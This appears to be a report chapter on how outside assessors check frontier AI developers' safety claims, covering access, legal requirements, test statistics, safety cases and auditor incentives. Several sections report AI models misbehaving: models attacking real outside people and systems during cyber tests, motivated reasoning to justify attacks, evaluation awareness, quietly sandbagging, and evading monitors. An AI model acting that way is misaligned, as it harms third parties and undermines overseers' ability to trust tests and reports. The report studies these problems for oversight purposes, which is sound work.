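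OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, also include a period for fixing problems before findings are published, reports Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a way round a safeguard that people could exploit at once, but less sense when it finds that the company's tests were poor, since nobody can attack a system with that information. A fixed deadline would prevent the repair period from delaying publication indefinitely.

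### Why developers hold evidence back

The strongest reason for limiting access is security. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every additional person or computer with access gives attackers another possible way to steal them. Assessors are attractive targets because they may hold secrets from several companies. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

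Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern. Anthropic names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data and train cheaper imitations. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the information could speed up other developers, which is also a serious safety argument for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

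Privacy limits what companies can share from logs, which may contain customers' medical questions or unpublished research. Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A complete account of how a model helped design a pathogen, or how an agent avoided its monitors, would help people who want to cause harm.

These are good reasons to restrict what assessors publish, but weaker reasons to restrict what they see. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. An AI company could let a few assessors read its most sensitive files on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and give the rest of the team only a summary.

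### Checking without handing over the secret

The simplest technical safeguard is a secure environment, in which assessors work on the company's machines and can't take data away. OpenAI uses one for its embedded assessors. It also provides Transluce with the devices and pays for the computing. Staff time is probably the main expense. For the November report, METR's staff at Anthropic worked roughly 27 person-weeks over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, their assessment will take two person-years.

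A secure environment protects the company from the assessor, but the assessor still has to trust that the machine runs the model the company says it does. *Attested computation* lets the assessor check this. A special processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement identifying the exact software and model it has loaded. The assessor verifies the signature with the chip maker's public key. In 2024, Zhu and others measured how much this slows Nvidia's H100 chips and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical language-model queries.

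The assessor still has to trust the hardware, which is in the hands of the company being checked. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory to extract the secret keys behind such signatures. A company willing to tamper with its own servers could in principle forge the signatures. Assessors can make this harder by inspecting the machines or using a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

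Cryptographic proofs, like those from Anthropic's FlashProve prototype, can show which model produced a response without requiring trust in the hardware. They would rule out the cheating in Goyal and colleagues' second experiment without revealing any of the model's internals to the auditor. To certify a benchmark score, the company would need to commit in advance to the questions and the scoring program as well as the model.

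Such proofs are still expensive. ARC Prize's best run of Astra cost about $19,000. If FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times applied to the whole bill, a proved version of that run would cost between $1.3 million and $1.8 million. A company could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of answers, picked by the assessor after the run. If the company had faked 5% of the answers, a sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

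Neither method shows how many unfavourable runs the company discarded, or whether the test measured anything useful. They also can't replace access to people and records when a claim concerns the company's conduct, since a proof about a model's output can't show that managers responded properly to a warning.

### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluations as well as internal ones. It makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it,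 including its source code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside assessors, and must report how far such assessors were involved when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require them to hire any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both California's requirements and the European code. SB 53 also requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines them too narrowly to cover the Hugging Face breach.

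New York State's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It centres on published safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents. New York City already requires something closer to an audit for a different kind of system. Employers who use automated hiring tools must have them independently checked for bias every year. Goyal and colleagues found that, for this kind of audit, data mattered more than access to the model's internals.

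Federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies, but they were still proposals when Goyal and colleagues wrote in late November. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord. An assessor's access to a frontier developer in the United States therefore depends mostly on pledges and private contracts, and the developer largely decides what those contracts allow.

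## Judging claims that a system is safe

Assessors who get every record they ask for still have to decide what the records show. A developer that says a model is safe enough to use is predicting that some harm will not happen, often one that has never happened before.

Developers mostly claim that a risk is low, and unlike a theorem, such a claim can withstand many counterexamples. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment "very low". By August several of its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company raised the rating to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The change was reasonable, but outsiders can't tell from such ratings how many more incidents would make the risk "moderate".

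Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers this much harder to measure than ability. Testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, as well as whether it could.

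### How many clean tests a claim needs

If a model passes all n tests, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. To support a claim that a model fails at most once in a million tasks, they therefore need about three million tests without a failure, and more if any failures occur.

| Failures seen in n tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed to support one in a million |
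|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers cost about $12 each in the second round of First Proof, so three million tests at that price would cost $36 million. Even if the model passed every test, it could still fail about once a day when handling a million tasks a day. That rate is acceptable for rude emails but not for working pathogen designs.

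Testers can run far fewer tests by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose that a model can do serious harm only when it is stuck on a task and has access to a system it shouldn't touch, and that this happens once in 10,000 tasks. The overall failure rate is then the chance of that situation multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves in it. If the model doesn't misbehave in 300 tests of the situation, testers can put the chance of misbehavior there below 1%, and the overall failure rate below one in a million. This works only if testers know how often the situation arises and are right that the harm can't happen elsewhere.

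The tests also have to be independent. Three million tests that reword the same hundred situations are closer to a hundred tests, because a model that behaves well in one version of a situation will probably behave well in the others.

### When the model recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, which may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose it recognises a fraction a of the n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − a)n tests are informative, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − a)n). A bound of one in a million then takes thirty million tests if the model recognises 90% of them, and no number of tests can establish it if the model recognises them all.

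Nobody knows how often a model suspects that it is being tested. Testers can count how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but a model could take this into account without writing it down. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra voiced this suspicion far more than its predecessor, even though it puts less of its thinking into words, so the true rate may be higher still. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that this awareness made Apollo's results much less informative.

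### A small safety case

Testing alone can't support a claim about very rare failures, so developers write a safety case, which combines test results with other reasons to believe the system is safe. A small safety case might cover an AI agent that answers a shop's customer emails and issues refunds.

The shop claims that the agent can't give away more than $1,000 a day. It argues that the payment system rejects any refund above $50 and issues no more than 20 refunds a day, whatever the agent requests, and that the agent has no other way to move money. As evidence, the shop supplies the payment system's settings, the results of engineers' attempts to exceed both limits, and a list of every account the agent can use.

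A reviewer then looks for objections. She notices that the shop runs three copies of the agent and that the payment system counts each copy's refunds separately, so the real limit is $3,000. The shop can repair the argument by making the copies share one counter, or it can weaken its claim by raising the stated limit to $3,000. The reviewer might also ask when somebody last updated the list of accounts.

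This case doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the agent can recognise a test. A claim that the agent will treat customers fairly would be much harder to support, because no payment limit can guarantee fairness. Claims about the most capable models also tend to be harder to support. If a model writes much of its developer's code, the developer can't rely on a $50 payment limit and has to argue partly from how the model is likely to behave.

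### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet, and that safety case should have identified the danger.

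The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, had failed. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified open and another 30% unclassified, yet presented the task as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, raised no objection and had not read BAE's reports.

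Thirty years of flying is evidence, but only about the aircraft that flew and how its crews used it. The RAF added mid-air refuelling in 1982, long after the hot pipe was designed. People writing a safety case should check whether such a change has created a new danger, but they have little reason to look hard if they already believe it hasn't. Haddon-Cave proposed calling these documents "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

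AI developers have similar reasons to expect good news, since they have spent heavily on their models and their staff use them every day without disaster. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a criticism of the letter in which Anthropic first explained to Congress why its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, but later retreated from this claim. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them.

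Anthropic's August risk report is much better than the Nimrod case. The report includes a section on ways its argument might fail, and Anthropic raised its risk rating when the evidence worsened. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss, but it can hardly be the independent reader that the Nimrod case lacked, because the assessment concerns models from its own family.

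### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low for the models it had on July 15, 2026. These included Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable unreleased model that its staff used heavily. The company was considering the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later.

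The first of the report's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. Much of the rest depends on this claim. For example, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment "very unlikely" based on four sub-claims, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Two of these reasons are Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Both depend on the company having been able to notice misalignment, so both fail if a model can hide it.

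Passing a company's checks is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a flawed model would probably pass too. Suppose, for illustration, that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and that a sound model always passes. If a flawed model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a flaw to about 0.6%. If a flawed model can hide its flaw well enough to pass 80% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 8%.

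METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This is a serious criticism, because if the methods would produce the same result either way, that result isn't evidence that the risk is low.

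Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic also won't hold for long, because it depends on the model's limited capabilities and gets weaker with every more capable model. A conclusion based on good safeguards might still apply to later models.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but didn't alter any of its conclusions.

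Anthropic's search for its own incidents gives another reason to doubt that it would notice everything. The company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and in July disclosed three break-ins. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the set in August only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed them, and the search found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, but it could have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to excuse.

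METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress and said its models hadn't crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

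Mathematicians also sometimes accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it, such as when they believe a theorem but see a gap in its proof. They can leave the theorem unproved for years, but a company already using the model has to decide what to do in the meantime. Outsiders' best guess that the risk is low is a weak basis for using a more capable model.

### Two reports on Claude Mythos 5

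In July 2026 AISI tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, running it 122 times. AISI reported in August that in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

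AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI accepted that its own choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour". AISI and Anthropic then each investigated the model's conduct and published their findings on October 23.

The two groups started from the same evidence. A few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts, and the groups discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement about what happened is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would have been. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, starting with a detailed look at the worst. Those nine were 21% of its 43 runs, but with so few runs, the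 true rate on that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

AISI focused on the worst run and experimented with it. Models on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each version 25 times.

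Once the summary contained about four of these additions, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model what it considers wrong is evidently a less reliable test of safety than observing what it does.

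AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reading the evidence in favor of the conclusion that would let it finish its task. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic released it in June 2026. The researchers found no equally bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models did, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them.

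That is fairly strong evidence of a bias but weaker evidence about its cause. AISI suspects that training rewarded reasoning that helped models complete tasks, whether or not it was sound, but it couldn't check this without the training records, which Anthropic has. AISI also relied on the models' own written reasoning and answers, and used Claude Opus 5, one of the models it was investigating, to classify the results. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would do harm, they found a clear gap in only three models.

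Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence also affects monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own analysis, the company's monitor would probably have missed the model's conduct in a separate incident because the model's reasoning made the conduct look legitimate. Developers who cite monitoring in a safety case usually assume that a model's reasoning will reveal misconduct. This assumption may fail when a model has convinced itself of something false, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

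### Did the newer models improve?

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges that gave them a chance to attack an outsider. It ran each challenge two to five times.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
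| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zero results shouldn't be equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further, and its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, did go further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered an attack wrong or outside its task. If its 300 runs were independent, its failure rate in such challenges is below about 1%. But those runs covered only 100 different challenges, and if it always did the same thing when a challenge was repeated, the upper bound is about 3%.

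Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether newer Claude models did better because training improved them or because they realised they were being evaluated. AISI did not confidently credit better training, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. AISI also found that, in the replayed incident, models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack.

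AISI is right to be cautious, because this test can't separate the two explanations, though better training could still explain part of the improvement, and perhaps most of it. The records of Anthropic's internal use might help, since a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test. AISI has also arranged for METR to review the transcripts of the incident independently.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did better than its predecessor in both Anthropic's simulation and AISI's, but its failure rate was about a hundred times higher in Anthropic's, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often it would misbehave in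 ordinary use.

Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated that its tools' responses were fake. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case 32% would overstate how often it would attack in a real setting. AISI recommends taking such conduct seriously anyway, because models can also mistake real surroundings for fake ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. At a million tasks a day, that would be 7,600 tasks a day.

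### A model that quietly does worse

A model can also mislead assessors by doing less than it could. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it, at least when the company pushed the model to evade them. Suppose a model disapproves of some safety research and quietly completes only 20% of its coding tasks when it could complete 40%. An assessor who saw only that result would probably conclude that the tasks were too hard for the model.

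The assessor could look for this by giving the model two sets of equally hard tasks and describing only one of them as safety research. A large gap between the scores would suggest that the model was holding back. But the comparison would not detect a model that held back equally on both sets.

In its risk report, Anthropic calls this kind of danger "diffuse sandbagging" and argues that any catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. The same danger weakens METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low, which was the models' limited capabilities. A low score is poor evidence of limited capability if the model may be holding back.

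## Who pays for checking and who gains from the claim

A developer profits when outsiders believe its claims. Most people who could contradict it either rely on it for access or money, or get nothing for checking. These incentives affect which errors people look for and how long the others go uncorrected, but they don't make any particular claim false.

### What each party stands to gain

The developer gains most when experts quickly accept its claim, because customers, investors and job candidates respond to an announcement within days. It gains almost as much when experts say nothing, since a claim that nobody challenges usually stands. A careful rejection helps the developer only if the criticism arrives privately and in time to fix the claim. Prize money hardly matters to the developer. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives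 an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, ten times the prize. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize and said it released the result to report on its AI's progress.

A paid assessor has good reason to be careful because its business depends on its reputation for being right. But it also wants the next contract, and it may lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. Quick approval pleases the client, and the assessor's safest choice is often a report that makes few firm claims.

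Staying silent is usually sensible for an unpaid academic, because checking a long proof can take weeks and everyone benefits from the verdict whether or not they helped. Reviewers who quickly endorse a famous result at least get their names attached to it, while those who check carefully and find a mistake earn some gratitude only if they find it first. Some people do the work anyway, like the three unpaid reviewers of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

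A journal that quickly accepts a famous proof gets attention and citations but risks an embarrassing retraction. Hardly anyone hears about the bad papers it turns down. Editors who can't find a willing referee may let a difficult paper wait. A prize body can wait even longer, because a late award would do it little harm, while a wrong one would damage its reputation.

Investors who already own part of a developer want its claims accepted quickly, because that raises the value of their shares. Investors still deciding whether to buy shares would pay for an accurate verdict, but if careful checking leads them to reject a claim, they have good reason to keep that to themselves. Governments have mixed interests, since the same government may buy a model, regulate it and boast about it as a national success. Accepting a claim quickly helps a government boast, rejecting it after careful checking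 protects ministers from blame if something goes wrong, and saying nothing delays the choice between the two.

### When overclaiming pays

Suppose a developer gains G more from an overclaim that stands than from an accurate claim, and loses L if somebody exposes the overclaim, which happens with probability p. The developer benefits on average from overclaiming when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is when p is below G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, that threshold is 25%.

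The model applies even if nobody lies, because a company that checks flattering results less carefully than disappointing ones will also overclaim and will save effort on checking.

An overclaim is exposed only if somebody checks it, finds the error and publishes it. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance of exposure, p, is only 20%, so overclaiming is worthwhile for the developer even though the checkers are good at finding errors. Raising the chance of publication to 90% would raise p to 36%, and overclaiming would no longer be worthwhile. An assessor's right to publish can therefore matter as much as its skill. Requiring a Lean proof raises p close to 100% for a false theorem but does little to expose a false account of who found a true one.

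L depends on what happens after a claim is exposed. When Thomas Bloom exposed the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, OpenAI suffered little more than embarrassment. The claim was probably careless rather than dishonest, but a company that expected to lose a lot from such a mistake would have asked Bloom first. L would be higher if customers could cancel their contracts, if false statements led to fines, or if corrections reached the people who read the original claim.

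Higher penalties don't help much when exposure is very unlikely. If the chance of exposure (p) is 5%, the loss from exposure (L) has to exceed 190 to deter an overclaim worth 10. Delay also favours the developer. A developer that closes a funding round before anyone finds the error keeps its gain (G) even after exposure, so overclaiming pays whenever G exceeds pL. If L is three times G, the chance of exposure needed to deter overclaiming then rises from 25% to 33%.

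Developers can cause such delays by withholding details. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest leads AI companies to keep key details of their work private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but it did not publish the system's methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. An exaggerated announcement could have gone uncorrected for just as long, though nothing suggests that this one was exaggerated.

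News coverage can increase what a developer gains from a claim. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris describes a worry, shared by optimists and pessimists, that the media repeat industry publicity uncritically.

The model treats each claim separately, but a developer that makes claims every month also risks its future credibility. This makes L larger for closely watched companies. Nobody has measured G or L for an AI announcement, so the model is useful mainly for comparing remedies.

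### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed auditors' incentives and measured the effects. Factories there that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit.

Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years running, and anyone who filed a false report could lose their certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

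The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each factory an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

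In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges repeated readings at factories under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

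| System | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't come only from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

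About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because they put less into the water. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a reading slightly above the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit. In terms of the model, better audits raised p for every factory, but L was large only for the worst polluters.

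The evidence for an effect on reports is stronger than the evidence for an effect on emissions. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall in pollution to about 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to believe that the extreme readings were real. They also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't separate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. After more than two years, auditors and the people repeating their readings might have started to collude.

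The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, though these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat system could work almost unchanged for benchmark scores on released models. A central fund would pay each tester a flat fee, someone other than the developer would pick the tester, and a second tester would rerun a random fifth of the results. If a tester falsified ten results, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them would be rerun (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

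Safety assessments are harder to repeat in this way. A second measurement of dirty water shows whether the first was roughly right, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between two assessors about whether a model would undermine its developer. A fund therefore can't easily pay assessors for accuracy. It could instead plant known flaws in some models and pay assessors partly for finding them, much as researchers have hidden an objective in a model and asked teams to discover it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Assessors might still miss natural flaws that look nothing like the planted ones.

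Random assignment also needs plenty of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could take the same readings. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they have different skills. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, couldn't simply replace METR in a review of a company's safety practices. An assessor also needs weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need this kind of time to learn a company's workings.

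The largest difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could have a factory's electricity cut off, whereas an American AI developer would mostly just be embarrassed by a more accurate report.

Credit rating agencies seem to face the same conflict of interest as the small audit firms in Gujarat, because companies that issue debt often pay the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Another study examined how a single agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold to investors in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the teams predicted later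 downgrades, so some of the agency's staff could evidently see the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee over a bad rating but still lets the client choose the agency.

### Credit for checking a proof

Mathematicians build their reputations by proving theorems and get much less credit for confirming other people's, which referees usually do anonymously. Even the commenter who found the error in Norbert Blum's P ≠ NP paper is known only as "vloodin".

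The million-dollar Millennium Prizes follow the same pattern. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) lets the institute divide a prize among several solvers and include anyone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution. The rules make no provision for the people who check the solution, such as the three teams that spent years writing out Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Deciding which earlier work to reward is also difficult. Perelman turned down his prize partly because the institute left out Richard Hamilton, whose ideas he had built on.

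The institute nevertheless relies heavily on other people's checking. It doesn't accept submissions, but waits for publication in a refereed outlet and then for at least two years of scrutiny. It judges acceptance by the articles, books, conferences and awards concerning the solution. It considers appointing its own committee only after that, with at least three members, two of them experts in the field. It doesn't explain its decision to authors and can keep its deliberations secret for 50 years. These rules protect it from pressure, but if it turned a proof down, other mathematicians would not learn why.

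In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, the institute called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but announced no prize. It expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and says its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. No refereed outlet has published the proof, so the two-year waiting period has probably not begun. The institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, but even then a prize is unlikely before the end of 2028.

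Alpöge and Claude's proof is correct, and the lack of a prize is no reason to doubt it. The institute also wants people to understand the proof, which is a reasonable condition for a prize meant to promote understanding. But the prize money would go to whoever solved the problem, and the mathematicians now trying to explain 17 million lines of code would get none.

### Mathematicians object

Two public statements in 2026 criticised AI companies' incentives. The first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), came out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, the Netherlands. A working group of 16 people published it on June 2, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration tells policymakers that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. It objects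 to companies announcing results by press release on "market timelines", often without a paper that would let others judge them. It argues that such announcements tend to play down earlier human work and to present success on particular mathematical tasks as evidence of general reasoning ability.

The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for correctness and keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues. It also calls for public funding for laboratories that study automated mathematics and don't depend on industry. Three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, it advised professional bodies to prepare to get involved when someone claims a major result by unconventional means.

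Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, says in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that AI offers fantastic possibilities to people who use it honestly and competently, but she calls most of what is going on "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

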